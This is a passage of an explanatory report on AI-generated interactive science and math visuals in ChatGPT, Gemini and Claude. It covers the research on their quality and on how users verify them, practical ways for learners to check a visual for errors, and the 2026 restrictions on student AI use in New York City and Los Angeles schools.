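Google has published far more about its method than OpenAI has. Its paper *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model writes a complete web page for each prompt. The model can search the web and generate images as it writes. Small programs called post-processors then correct common problems in the code, and the user's browser displays the resulting page directly.

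The model also gets long instructions. An early version, which the researchers published as an illustration, had about 3,000 words. It required the model to build an interactive application even when a line of text would do, such as a working clock for a question about the time. For a question about an ant colony, the model had to write a simulation with controls for the number of ants and food sources. Before writing any code, it had to think of about a dozen features and discard the weak ones. It also had to search the web to verify facts about people, places and events.

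OpenAI instead lets ChatGPT leave a simple answer as text. This seems better for students, since someone who only needs the value of the gas constant doesn't need an application.

Leviathan and colleagues distinguish their method from "Templated UI," in which a model fills in widgets from a fixed library. They argue that letting the model write code freely makes games, simulators and unusual visualizations possible. If Wheatley's account is correct, OpenAI chose something closer to templated UI, although a library with enough small parts could be much more flexible than a few finished widgets.

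### Which results did people prefer?

To test their system, the Google researchers randomly selected 100 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and excluded eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. They showed human raters two results for the same prompt and asked which they preferred. The last column of the table below gives the remaining share, where raters had no preference.

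| Compared with | Preferred the generated page | Preferred the alternative | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website made by a human expert | 35.3% | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| Chatbot answer with headings, lists and tables | 82.8% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| Top Google search result | 90.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The generated pages did at least as well as the experts' in half of the comparisons. The experts were freelance web developers who earned $100 to $130 per site and spent three to five hours on each, on average. They could use AI tools, and some did. A company that spent months on a single physics simulation would presumably have done better.

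The raters also saw finished pages, so they never had to wait for one. On a second set of 100 prompts, which the researchers chose themselves, raters preferred the generated page to the formatted chatbot answer 90.5% of the time. These prompts included "Explain thermodynamics using a coffee maker," but also questions about air fryers and summer dresses. The results suggest that people would welcome a generated interface for a science question, but not that they would understand the science better. Raters were judging what they liked, which the trials described earlier showed is a poor guide to learning.

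The quality of the model made a large difference. The researchers rated each version with Elo scores, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another. Pages by Gemini 3 scored 1,707 and pages by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1,333, partly because the older model often produced broken pages. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the newer model would win about 90% of the time. Replacing the long instructions with minimal ones lowered the score by only 57 points, which means the version with long instructions would win about 58% of the time.

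A prebuilt module works equally well whichever model is running the chat. If the model composes the interface, a student on ChatGPT's free plan using Luna may get a worse one than a subscriber using Sol. OpenAI has not published a comparison, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Claude's custom visuals

Anthropic's *Custom visuals in chat and Cowork* explains that Claude also builds each visual from scratch, in HTML, and decides when one would help. The user can move sliders, click buttons and expand the visual to full screen. The feature is available to all Claude users on the web and in the desktop app, but not in the iPhone or Android apps. It is still in beta, and Anthropic warns that quality and complexity will vary and that Claude may not produce a visual when the user expects one. Anthropic recommends its more powerful Opus models for complex visuals, which is consistent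 with Google's results.

Claude can change a visual when the user asks, for example by adding a third option to a comparison. In an ordinary chat, clicking part of a visual can also send Claude a follow-up question about that part. This partly solves a problem with ChatGPT's modules, where it is unclear whether the chatbot receives the values a student sets.

Anthropic compares the visuals to sketches on a whiteboard. They stay in the conversation, but Claude doesn't save them separately unless the user asks. A user can copy one as an image, download it as a file or turn it into an artifact, Anthropic's name for something Claude makes for people to keep and share.

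### Speed and consistency

Free-form code is slow mainly because the model has to write so much of it. If a model writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, a 6,000-token simulation takes a minute, while a 300-token list of ready-made parts takes three seconds. Google's system often needed a minute or two, though some of that time may have gone to searching and making images. Leviathan and colleagues found that letting people use a page before it was complete cut the wait by about half. OpenAI's change in August was the same kind of improvement. OpenAI has not published times for Intelligent UI, but a component library should be faster than free-form code if the model mostly fills in parts.

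| | Set modules | Component library | Free code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ChatGPT's March modules | Intelligent UI, by Wheatley's account | Gemini's dynamic view, Claude's custom visuals |
| Questions that can get a visual | Those on the list | Those that the parts suit | Almost any |
| What developers can check in advance | The whole module | Each part | The instructions and a sample of results |
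| Wait | Little or none | Probably short | Up to a minute or two in Google's system |
| Asking the same question again | Same module | Same parts, perhaps in another arrangement | Possibly a completely different visual |

Developers can make interfaces look consistent even when the model writes the code freely. When the Google researchers added more detailed instructions on colors and fonts, including for a style they called "Wizard Green," the model also matched the icons and generated images to the style. A Claude user can ask for all visuals to be pink, and Claude will save that preference.

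Content is harder to keep consistent when the model composes the interface. Two students who ask about Ohm's law may get equally attractive visuals, one with a fixed voltage and the other with a fixed current, and come away with opposite ideas of how resistance affects heat. A teacher who had planned a lesson around one of the visuals would have to explain the difference.

### How does a wing produce lift?

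Lift is not among the 25 topics that OpenAI named in March. If it isn't one of the unnamed topics either, a student with only the March modules would get a written answer to this question.

If OpenAI added lift as a topic, a team would probably start with the standard formula, L = ½ρv²SC. L is the lift, ρ the density of the air, v the plane's speed, S the area of the wing and C the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the oncoming air. For a simple symmetrical wing, C rises by roughly 0.1 for each degree of angle. With air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter, a speed of 60 meters per second, a wing of 16 square meters and an angle of 3 degrees, the lift is ½ × 1.2 × 3,600 × 16 × 0.3, or about 10,400 newtons, enough to hold up a small plane of about 1,060 kilograms. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift, while doubling the angle to 6 degrees doubles it.

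The team would then have to decide how far the angle slider should go. At around 15 degrees, the air stops following the top of the wing and the lift drops, which pilots call a stall. A module that kept adding 0.1 per degree would show ten times as much lift at 30 degrees as at 3. Someone who knew about wings would notice this in testing, and could either stop the slider at 15 degrees or make the lift fall beyond that point. Every student would then get the corrected version, even one who wanted to know how planes can fly upside down, and it might not include negative angles.

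With a component library, the model could combine a labeled diagram of a wing, much like the bicycle diagram in OpenAI's demonstration, with sliders for speed and angle and a graph of the lift. The sliders would work because people had tested them, but whether the graph included the stall would depend on what the model wrote each time. Unless the library had a component for showing airflow, the student might see the lift change without seeing how the air moved.

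A model that writes free-form code could draw the air flowing around the wing, let the student tilt the wing, and turn it over if the student asked about flying upside down. But the code would have to specify how the air moves, and the model might follow a popular but mistaken explanation, which says that air going over the wing has farther to travel and must speed up to reach the back edge at the same time as the air below. In reality, the air above gets there first. An animation in which the two streams meet at the back edge would look just as convincing as a correct one.

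A teacher could generate the visual before the lesson and check whether lift drops when the wing tilts past 15 degrees and which stream of air reaches the back edge first. With Claude, the teacher could then download a version that passed both checks as an HTML file and share it, so that the whole class used the same visual.

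## How far can a learner trust the visuals?

Students can't judge a visual's accuracy by how smoothly it moves. An animated wing that wrongly keeps gaining lift at 30 degrees moves just as smoothly as one that stalls at 15. Nobody appears to have measured how often ChatGPT's modules or Intelligent UI get math and science wrong. OpenAI did not explain in its March announcement how it checks the modules. Grover, the math teacher it quoted, praised their emphasis on understanding but did not comment on their accuracy. Reviewers who tried the two features reported one broken control and no wrong formulas, but they don't seem to have checked the formulas.

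### What can go wrong

The examples in this part are constructed, except for those from TechRadar's reviewer.

The most obvious fault is a wrong formula or calculation. For example, a module on the area of a circle might use the circumference formula, 2πr, instead of πr². With a radius of 2 centimeters, both formulas give about 12.57, so a student who checked only that value would miss the error. With a radius of 4 centimeters, the module would give about 25.1, but the area is about 50.3 square centimeters.

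A figure can also fail to match a correct formula. Web pages usually measure vertical positions downward from the top, while math graphs measure them upward. If the code doesn't convert between the two, the module can display y = 2x + 1 and calculate every value correctly but draw a line that falls from left to right. A student new to slopes might conclude that a line with a positive slope goes down.

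The text beside a figure may contradict it. For example, ChatGPT might write that doubling a cylinder's radius doubles its volume, while the figure correctly shows the volume quadrupling. A student who notices this still has to find out which is right. Sometimes both are right, such as when the text describes a circuit with a fixed voltage and the figure shows one with a fixed current.

Students can also learn the wrong idea from a visual that contains no errors. For example, a module on exponential decay might start with 100 grams of a radioactive substance and have a time slider that stops after one half-life, when 50 grams remain. Halfway along the slider, about 71 grams remain, compared with 75 if the decay followed a straight line. The curve is so close to straight that a student might expect the substance to be gone after two half-lives, when 25 grams would actually remain.

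The coin-flip module may have misled TechRadar's reviewer in this way. The reviewer describes its chart as showing the results of simulated coin tosses, but also reports that fair coins made all four squares equal. The squares almost certainly showed calculated probabilities, because 100 simulated pairs of tosses would produce each of the four outcomes exactly 25 times only about once in 1,000 attempts. This may just be loose wording, but someone who took the chart for real tosses might expect four pairs of tosses to produce each outcome once, which happens only about 9% of the time. The reviewer's remark about diagonal movement in the distance module was true only for some positions of the points.

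### What reviewers found in Intelligent UI

The clearest documented fault is a broken timer, reported in *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI* (Pathak, 2026). Pathak asked for a Formula 1 guide, a bill splitter, a coffee-brewing companion and a trip planner. The bill splitter worked well. The brewing companion looked impressive and let Pathak adjust the recipe, but its timer never worked, even after a complete rebuild. That fault is easy to notice. The Formula 1 guide didn't update itself, which ChatGPT disclosed in small print. A generated chart of carbon dioxide levels could become outdated in the same way.

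One reviewer did try a school science topic. In 爱范儿's *全网首个可交互诺贝尔文学奖书单来了，这是GPT-6最好玩的新功能* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, they asked how to use an alcohol lamp, a small burner common in school chemistry. ChatGPT looked for information first and took about 52 seconds to produce six interactive steps. Users could skip to the parts they didn't know, such as why they should never blow out the flame. The reviewer mentioned no mistakes, but didn't mention comparing the steps with a textbook. A mistake here could injure someone, and a student can't test these steps by moving a slider, as they could with a formula.

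According to TechRadar's *Forget downloading apps*, Intelligent UI has no fixed format, so these tests cover very little of what it can do. A teacher who tried ten randomly chosen science questions and found no errors could be fairly confident only that fewer than about 26% of the visuals for such questions were wrong. With 30 questions and no errors, the limit would be about 10%.

### Can software check an interactive explanation?

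Nobody can check every generated visual by hand, so Wang, Wang and Wen (2026) tried to automate part of the work in *Evaluating Interactivity*. Their system, EE-Eval, scores "explorable explanations," which readers can manipulate. It represents each one as a finite state machine, a map of the situations the page can be in and the actions that move it between them. A lesson on sorting numbers might have the states "unsorted," "comparing," "swapping" and "sorted," with a button that moves the page from one to another.

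A language model reads the page's code and writes this map. EE-Eval compares it with an ideal map for the same concept. Experts designed a few of the ideal maps, and a language model produced the others, with some human checking. The structure of the map, such as the number of states and actions, determines 40% of the score. For example, if the ideal map has six states and the page has four, the similarity for that part is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Another 40% depends on whether the labels have similar meanings, and only an exact match earns the last 20%.

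Wang and colleagues tested 2,497 explanations of 127 computer science concepts, written by six AI models. Six people trained in computer science rated a sample of 166, with two raters for each. EE-Eval's scores had a correlation of 0.728 with the human ratings for interactivity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so they accounted for about 53% of the variation in those ratings. The correlation was 0.530 for an AI model that judged screenshots. It was −0.600 for automatic tests that operated the controls, which means that they tended to give higher scores to pages that people rated lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the test scripts broke easily on complex designs.

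EE-Eval did much worse on a second set of explanations, which the researchers chose for their misleading surface features, such as attractive graphics with poor interaction. Its correlation with the interactivity ratings fell to 0.210, a value that could be due to chance. Scores from the model that judged screenshots still correlated with people's ratings of attractiveness (0.674), but had almost no correlation with their ratings of interactivity (−0.019). Students therefore have good reason not to treat a polished design as a sign of quality.

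The first set may also have been fairly easy. Two of the six models had only about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters and probably produced many obviously bad pages. The best of the six, GPT-5 Mini, scored 78.85%. GPT-4o mini scored lower than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its pages often worked but had missing or ambiguous states, so it was unclear where an action led. All six models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so these results provide little evidence about GPT-6.

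More importantly, EE-Eval doesn't check whether the content is correct. The circle module that calculates 2πr could get a perfect score if its slider, states and labels were all exactly right.

### Do people find more errors in interactive explanations?

Interactive explanations may still help people find errors for themselves. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* with 125 American undergraduates, using step-by-step solutions to grade-school word problems. Most of the solutions contained a planted error, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion.

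One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. The room is 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50 square feet. One could construct a unit error by dividing the 7,200 square inches by 12 instead of 144, which gives 600 square feet. Each step might look reasonable to someone reading quickly.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. The students judged ten solutions, nine of them wrong, and identified the faulty step when they thought there was one.

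| Format | Correct judgments | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in separate steps, with color-coded quantities | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram connecting the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The judgments are hard to interpret because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. A format that only made students more suspicious would therefore have raised scores. Locating the faulty step is a stronger test, and students given the diagram scored 19 percentage points higher on it than those given ordinary text. The differences in time between text and the other formats were not statistically significant.

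The paper also gives exactly the same statistical result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for correct judgments, faulty steps and time, which is almost certainly a copying mistake for at least two of them. The numbers do differ in the separate comparisons with ordinary text, which favor all three interactive formats on both measures of accuracy. The main finding is probably right, but it would be good for another team to repeat the study.

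The finding is less certain to apply to ChatGPT's modules. The formats in the study had no sliders. Students mostly stepped through a solution or followed colors and lines, and the researchers used templates to keep the displays consistent. The students also already knew grade-school math and had instructions to look for errors. A student who has just met the lens equation doesn't already know the material and has no such instructions.

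### Connecting a visual to a checked proof

Ideally, students wouldn't have to look for errors at all. Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to this in *Explorable Proofs* by connecting written proofs to Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One of their examples is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime when x is an integer greater than 2, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1) and both factors are greater than 1. A student can move a slider to 5 and see each step with numbers, ending in 24, or 4 × 6. At 2, the result is 3, which is prime, and the system marks the steps that fail so the student can see why the theorem excludes 2.

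An AI model writes the Lean version of the proof, and Lean checks it. The system then runs the proof on the student's value and puts the resulting numbers into the written explanation. This is safer than asking a chatbot to work out each example because Lean does the calculations.

Lean doesn't check everything the student sees, though. AI models also write the sentences around the numbers and link the Lean proof to the written one. For one proof, the system correctly recovered 19 of the 22 logical connections between steps. Two of the four proofs in the study needed several rounds of changes to the instructions before the results were satisfactory. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong worked example may be the worst kind of failure, because its connection to a formal proof could give it undeserved credibility.

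The same limits would apply to a math or science module. Lean could confirm that the area of a circle is πr², but the module might still draw the circle at the wrong size. In physics, Lean could confirm that I = V/R follows from V = IR, but not that either formula holds for a particular light bulb.

Sixteen computer science students each spent 15 minutes studying explorable proofs and 15 minutes studying other proofs with a written version and the chatbot Gemini, then answered questions from memory. Their answers scored an average of 2.59 out of 3 for correctness after using the explorable proofs and 1.67 after using the written proofs and chatbot. An instructor who didn't know which tool a student had used also preferred the proof descriptions students wrote after using the explorable version, in 77.5% of comparisons for one set of theorems and 90% for the other. However, students were no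 better at putting the steps of a proof in order after using the explorable version.

A study this small can show that an idea is promising, especially when each student tries both tools and the difference is large, but not how large the benefit would be for students in general. For example, 13 of the 16 students preferred the explorable proofs, but the true share among similar students could be from about 54% to 96%. The students were already comfortable with proofs, all four proofs were short, and nobody tested the students again later.

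The study also doesn't show that students benefited from the formal checking itself. Gemini had given correct answers in the researchers' pilot tests, so students probably saw correct math with both tools. The explorable proofs may have worked better because they were faster to experiment with. Students looked at an average of 10.8 examples in the proofs but asked Gemini only 2.8 questions.

### Does a slider expose errors or hide them?

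An error like the one in the faulty circle module can be easier or harder to catch in an interactive visual than in a written explanation. If a written explanation used only a circle with a radius of 2, the wrong formula would still give the right area, and the number would give the student no reason for doubt. In a module, the student can change the radius to 4 and see the area only double. Someone who knows that it should quadruple will spot the mistake immediately. But a written explanation also has to state its formula, which the student can compare with a textbook, while a module could display πr² and calculate 2πr in hidden code.

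The behavior of students who used explorable proofs provides some support for the idea that people test what they can move. Nine used the slider to choose values that broke the theorem's assumptions, and three typed in such values. Kambhamettu and colleagues compare this to stress testing. But these were experienced students who had just finished a tutorial on the tool, and they were testing the theorem rather than the software.

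Moving a variable exposes an error only if the student has some idea of what should happen. Pathak could tell that the coffee timer was broken because everyone knows what a timer does. A student who has never seen Coulomb's law may accept whatever the slider shows. So for beginners who use a visual alone, trusting it too much seems to be the bigger risk. Students who already know the topic or have a textbook open are more likely to benefit from being able to test the visual.

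Researchers could measure this by putting the same wrong formula in a module and in a written explanation, randomly assigning students to one of them, and counting how many in each group notice the error.

### How to check a visual

The easiest check is to ask ChatGPT whether the visual is correct, but this isn't very reliable. In *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* (Rosidi, 2026), ChatGPT reviewed its own work and corrected a row count but approved two wrong conclusions. That test involved data analysis rather than science visuals, but a model that gets a formula wrong could easily repeat the mistake when it checks the result. A worked example from a textbook is a better check because it is independent of ChatGPT.

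A student can also try settings for which the answer is easy to work out. The table gives some for topics on OpenAI's list.

| Topic | What to try | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Compound interest | $1,000 at 5% for one year, compounded once a year | The balance is $1,050 |
| Coulomb's law | Double the distance between the charges | The force falls to a quarter |
| Exponential decay | Wait for two half-lives | A quarter of the original amount remains |
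| Kinetic energy | 1,000 kilograms at 20 meters per second | The energy is 200,000 joules |
| Slope–intercept form | A positive slope and an intercept of 3 | The line rises to the right and crosses the vertical axis at 3 |
| Trig angle sum identity | Angles of 30 and 60 degrees | The sine of their sum is 1 |

Several of these would reveal a mistake with units. If the compound interest module treated 5% as the number 5, the balance would be $6,000. A speed of 20 meters per second is 72 kilometers per hour, and using 72 in the kinetic energy formula would give about 13 times the correct value. In the angle example, web code normally measures angles in radians, so a program that didn't convert from degrees would give about 0.894 instead of 1. That error is harder to catch without a known value, because both sides of the identity would still agree.

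A learner can spot a wrong formula from its units, without calculating anything. An area has to be in square centimeters, but 2πr is a length multiplied by plain numbers, so it is still a length.

Zero is worth trying because the right answer is often obvious. An object that isn't moving has no kinetic energy, and money at 0% interest doesn't grow. But a wrong formula can also pass this test. A common mistake is to think that (a + b)² equals a² + b², and both give a² when b is 0. When a is 3 and b is 4, the correct answer is 49, but the wrong formula gives 25. Small numbers can also be misleading, as with the circle of radius 2, so it is better to try at least one less convenient value, such as 7.

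Students who don't know the exact answer can check the visual with very large and very small values if they know roughly what the answer should be. In a right triangle with legs of 1,000 and 1, the hypotenuse should be barely longer than 1,000. In any right triangle, the hypotenuse must be longer than either leg and shorter than their sum. Students can also compare the drawing with the numbers. If one leg is twice as long as the other, it should look twice as long.

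None of this will reveal a wrong idea drawn from a correct visual, since every number will be right. To catch one, a learner can write down the apparent rule and look for a case that breaks it. The student who thinks the radioactive substance loses 50 grams every half-life could ask ChatGPT to extend the time slider, or calculate that the rule predicts an impossible −50 grams after three half-lives.

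## Who can use the modules, and what do schools allow?

A student needs little more than a free ChatGPT account to use the modules at home, but may not be able to open ChatGPT at school. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted students' use of generative AI, which creates text, images or other content on request.

### Age, accounts and advertising

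Students have to log in to ChatGPT to use the modules. Children under 13 may not use ChatGPT, and teenagers under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian, according to Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025). Anthropic was stricter at that time and required Claude's users to be at least 18. Under that rule, most high school students couldn't use Claude's custom visuals even if their parents agreed.

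OpenAI chose the topics for high school and college-age learners, so the age limit should exclude few of them. But some students are still 12 when they study the area of a circle in seventh grade. They would need to have an adult operate the module or use another tool, such as GeoGebra.

Free accounts include ads in some countries. When OpenAI announced its first test of ads in January 2026, it planned to show them to adults on the Free and Go plans in the United States, but not to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18. If that rule still applies, a high school student under 18 should not see ads beside a module unless the student gave a false age and OpenAI's prediction was wrong.

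OpenAI's sample questions at launch were in English, so it is less clear which other languages bring up a module. A student who gets no module in another language could try the same question in English, then ask ChatGPT to explain the result in the original language.

### Using a module without a mouse or without sight

A visual that depends on dragging and watching may exclude some students with disabilities. OpenAI does not mention screen readers or keyboard control in its release notes on Intelligent UI and flashcards, and nobody appears to have published an accessibility test of the modules.

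Some modules are probably more accessible than others. A standard web slider responds to the arrow keys, and a screen reader can announce its value. If the Pythagorean module uses such sliders, a blind student could set the two legs, but would also need to hear the new length of the hypotenuse. The module on the distance between two points is harder to use because it involves dragging the points around a grid. A student who can't drag would need another control, such as boxes for typing the coordinates. The most widely used standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, calls for keyboard access, and its latest version also calls for an alternative to dragging.

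Generated interfaces could make accessibility less predictable, since one answer may work with a keyboard and the next may not. A library of ready-made parts would help, because developers could test each part once with a screen reader.

To test a module, a student can press Tab until a slider is selected, move it with the arrow keys, and check whether the screen reader announces the result as well as the setting. If it doesn't, the student can ask ChatGPT for a table. A table of right triangles with legs of 3 and 4, 6 and 4, and 6 and 8 would show much of what the moving triangle shows.

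### ChatGPT for schools and colleges

An institution can give students and staff accounts through ChatGPT Edu, but they may not have every interactive feature. It is unclear whether they include the March modules, and OpenAI announced Intelligent UI only for Enterprise customers, in release notes that cover both Enterprise and Edu.

Edu administrators do have control over plugins, which can combine reusable instructions with connected apps. On August 4, 2026, OpenAI introduced plugins for college students, college educators and K–12 educators that can make interactive explanations from course materials. For example, a physics instructor could supply a lab handout and ask for a lens diagram with the same focal length as the lenses in the lab. This might prevent the visual from holding a different quantity fixed than the lesson does, but the instructor would still have to check it.

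None of these plugins is for K–12 students, so teachers in those schools would make the explanations. Since October 8, administrators of Edu workspaces with role-based controls have been able to make a plugin available, install it, or disable it for each role. A college could install the educators' plugin for its faculty and disable the students' plugin until the college had tried it.

School accounts also give students less privacy than personal ones. Edu members can lock a chat with a PIN, which hides it from their history and from search, but it stays in the message logs that the institution can obtain. In some workspaces, students must move their personal ChatGPT workspace into the institution's or deactivate it within seven days. They can export their conversations first.

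In November 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers, a free version for verified K–12 educators in the United States. Teachers can use it to prepare a visual or show one to a class, but it does not include student accounts.

### What New York and Los Angeles decided

Both districts announced their restrictions on September 2, 2026, for the 2026–27 school year. New York's appear on New York City Public Schools' policy page, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, and in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The details for Los Angeles come mostly from officials' statements to reporters, including those in Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* for the local news outlet LAist.

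| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students without access | Nearly 600,000, from 2-K (for two-year-olds) through eighth grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What they can't use | Software with generative AI for students | Generative AI on district laptops and tablets |
| High school | Limited use in pilots and career programs | No access on district devices |
| Teachers | May plan lessons with approved AI tools, but not grade with AI | May use AI on district devices |
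| Next step | Recommendations in April 2027 | Recommendations by the end of the school year |

New York's restrictions don't cover assistive technology in the formal support plans of students with disabilities, and the city makes exceptions for other tools that these students and English learners need. It also exempts the required reading and math assessments that students take on computers, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

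Up to 50,000 New York City high school students, about 17% of the total according to Chalkbeat, can take part in five pilots, each with a different tool and under a teacher's supervision. Mayor Zohran Mamdani ruled out ChatGPT and Claude for the pilots, according to *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Hidalgo wrote in *NYC's DOE AI Ban* (2026) that the city's schools block ChatGPT and similar services at every grade.

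The high school rules matter more for ChatGPT's modules than the ban that made the headlines. Most children in eighth grade or below are too young for a ChatGPT account anyway. High school students are old enough and are among the modules' intended users, but their schools have not approved ChatGPT for general classes.

Before the change, Los Angeles students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools if they had completed lessons on digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive. The spokesperson said the restrictions would apply while the district reviewed classroom uses and safeguards.

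Senior administrators made this decision without a school board vote. Blume (2026) reported in the Los Angeles Times article *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that they considered it consistent with the board's June vote to limit screen time. Board member Kelly Gonez had thought the old policy was still in force. Another member, Nick Melvoin, expressed "some discomfort" that the board hadn't made the decision, but neither member objected to the pause itself.

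Neither district seems to have lifted its restrictions since. The Los Angeles committee on AI next meets on December 9, 2026, and has meetings scheduled through April 7, 2027.

The districts could well change their minds again. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks soon after its release in late 2022, then lifted the block and set up an AI policy office, according to Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Education Week, 2026). In March 2026, the city proposed leaving most decisions about student use to individual teachers. It paused that plan after a backlash, and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted the draft "missed the mark," according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

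### The arguments for and against

Mayor Mamdani argued that there is too little evidence of a benefit. He said at the press conference that he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI helps elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. His claim roughly matches the trial evidence, since Google took part in the trial with the best results for those grades.

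Samuels made a different argument, that students learn by struggling with hard problems, and that this is how "an eighth grader learns to find 'x'." This is a strong objection to a chatbot that solves the equation, but it applies less to a graph that shows what happens when x changes, if the student still has to explain the change.

State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former middle school math teacher, recalled the arrival of Photomath in the late 2010s. The app let students photograph a math problem and get the answer with every step. The city gave teachers no policy for dealing with it, so Brisport welcomed one for generative AI.

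Sandra Martinez Roe, the parent of a Los Angeles fourth grader, told Education Week (2026) that AI was "not properly vetted" and a poor use of money that could pay for nurses, therapists and teaching assistants. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, supported turning off the most problematic features, partly because of student privacy. But *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that she preferred to let schools or communities decide rather than set one rule for a huge district.

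Some parents wanted New York to go further. Kelly Clancy, who leads Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, objected that high school students in the pilots would be "guinea pigs for big tech." Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids* (2026) reported that a majority of the City Council had asked for a two-year pause, and the city settled on one year.

Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York teacher and principal who now heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, was among the critics of the ban and called it a "knee-jerk reaction." He worried mainly about fairness, because children in richer families will learn to use AI at home while poorer children may not. For ChatGPT, this argument is stronger for teenagers in Los Angeles than for young children in New York, because OpenAI excludes young children regardless of family income.

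Richard Buery, head of the Robin Hood Foundation and a former deputy mayor of New York, objected to a blanket ban "without exceptions." The policy does have exceptions, and teachers can still use AI to prepare lessons, one of the uses Buery defended. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, was more concerned about enforcement. He feared that schools and individual teachers would have to work out after the fact whether their software complied.

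Unclear rules can also keep students from using AI. Matt Alonzo, a high school math and computer science teacher in St. Louis, told Education Week (2026) that many schools haven't specified which tools they allow. Teachers and students then turn to general tools such as ChatGPT, whose age limits exclude some students.

Surveys suggest that opinion about AI in schools is divided but not mostly hostile. The John Locke Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page from a think tank that favors light regulation, cites a U.S. Department of Education finding that 42% of public school leaders viewed student use of AI for education favorably and 31% unfavorably. It also cites figures from EdChoice, a group that supports school choice, showing that 52% of school parents supported AI in their child's classes and 66% wanted schools to teach students to use it responsibly. These figures are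 about AI in general, so a parent who likes interactive graphs but dislikes essay-writing chatbots could have answered either way.

### Do the rules treat a visual differently from a homework chatbot?

Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that when districts ban generative AI, they probably mean chatbots and tools that write an essay or solve a math problem for a student. Lee also expected "weird, unexpected edge cases," because companies are adding generative AI to so many products. ChatGPT's modules are a good example because the visual may be an ordinary simulation, but it comes with a chatbot that can do the homework.

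In Los Angeles, this distinction doesn't affect access. The school district's filter, Lightspeed, blocks any website or app in its AI category, so students can't open ChatGPT, whether to use a triangle with sliders or to get an essay. PhET's standard simulations should still work if the filter doesn't classify the site as an AI tool.

New York's rules allow more use of visuals. They apply only to generative AI, and the district lists simulations among the centrally approved instruction that doesn't count toward its screen time limits. Those limits otherwise rule out individual devices through second grade and recommend no more than 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. Students could use an approved simulation without generative AI for longer than those limits, but being a simulation would not exempt a module inside ChatGPT from the ban.

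The city also considered how AI tools treat a student's work when it selected the high school pilots. Edia, the math tool, coaches students through each step and prompts them to explain their reasoning. Students can use it for 20 minutes a week, in class and never for homework. Edia is closer to ChatGPT's study mode than to an interactive module, and its selection suggests that the city cares more about whether students do their own thinking than about whether answers include visuals.

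A saved visual is harder to classify. Suppose a teacher has an AI model write a simulation of a lens, checks it, and gives students the file without the chatbot. The file can't create new content, so it doesn't seem to meet New York's definition of generative AI. But the district's policy page doesn't address this case, and the district would have to approve the software for students. The teacher could also show the simulation on a classroom screen, since the district allows teacher-led screen use. The principal would be the right person to ask before the lesson.

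### Use at home

Neither district bans ChatGPT on a family's own laptop. In Los Angeles, Chief Academic Officer Pia Sadaqatmal said the district did not yet have a policy for devices it doesn't own. If a student logs in to a district profile on a personal device, the filter still blocks AI tools, but logging out removes the block.

New York's policy is also vague about AI use outside school. Many teachers had been asking how to respond when students use AI to cheat on homework, but Chalkbeat found no new guidance on this. Samuels said schools would need parents' help.

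A parent in either city can therefore let a 14-year-old use the Ohm's law module in the evening, even if the school blocks it during the day. The student should check the teacher's rules before using it for homework. A teacher may welcome the module when students are meant to explore the formula, but may not when the homework is meant to show whether they can rearrange V = IR by themselves.
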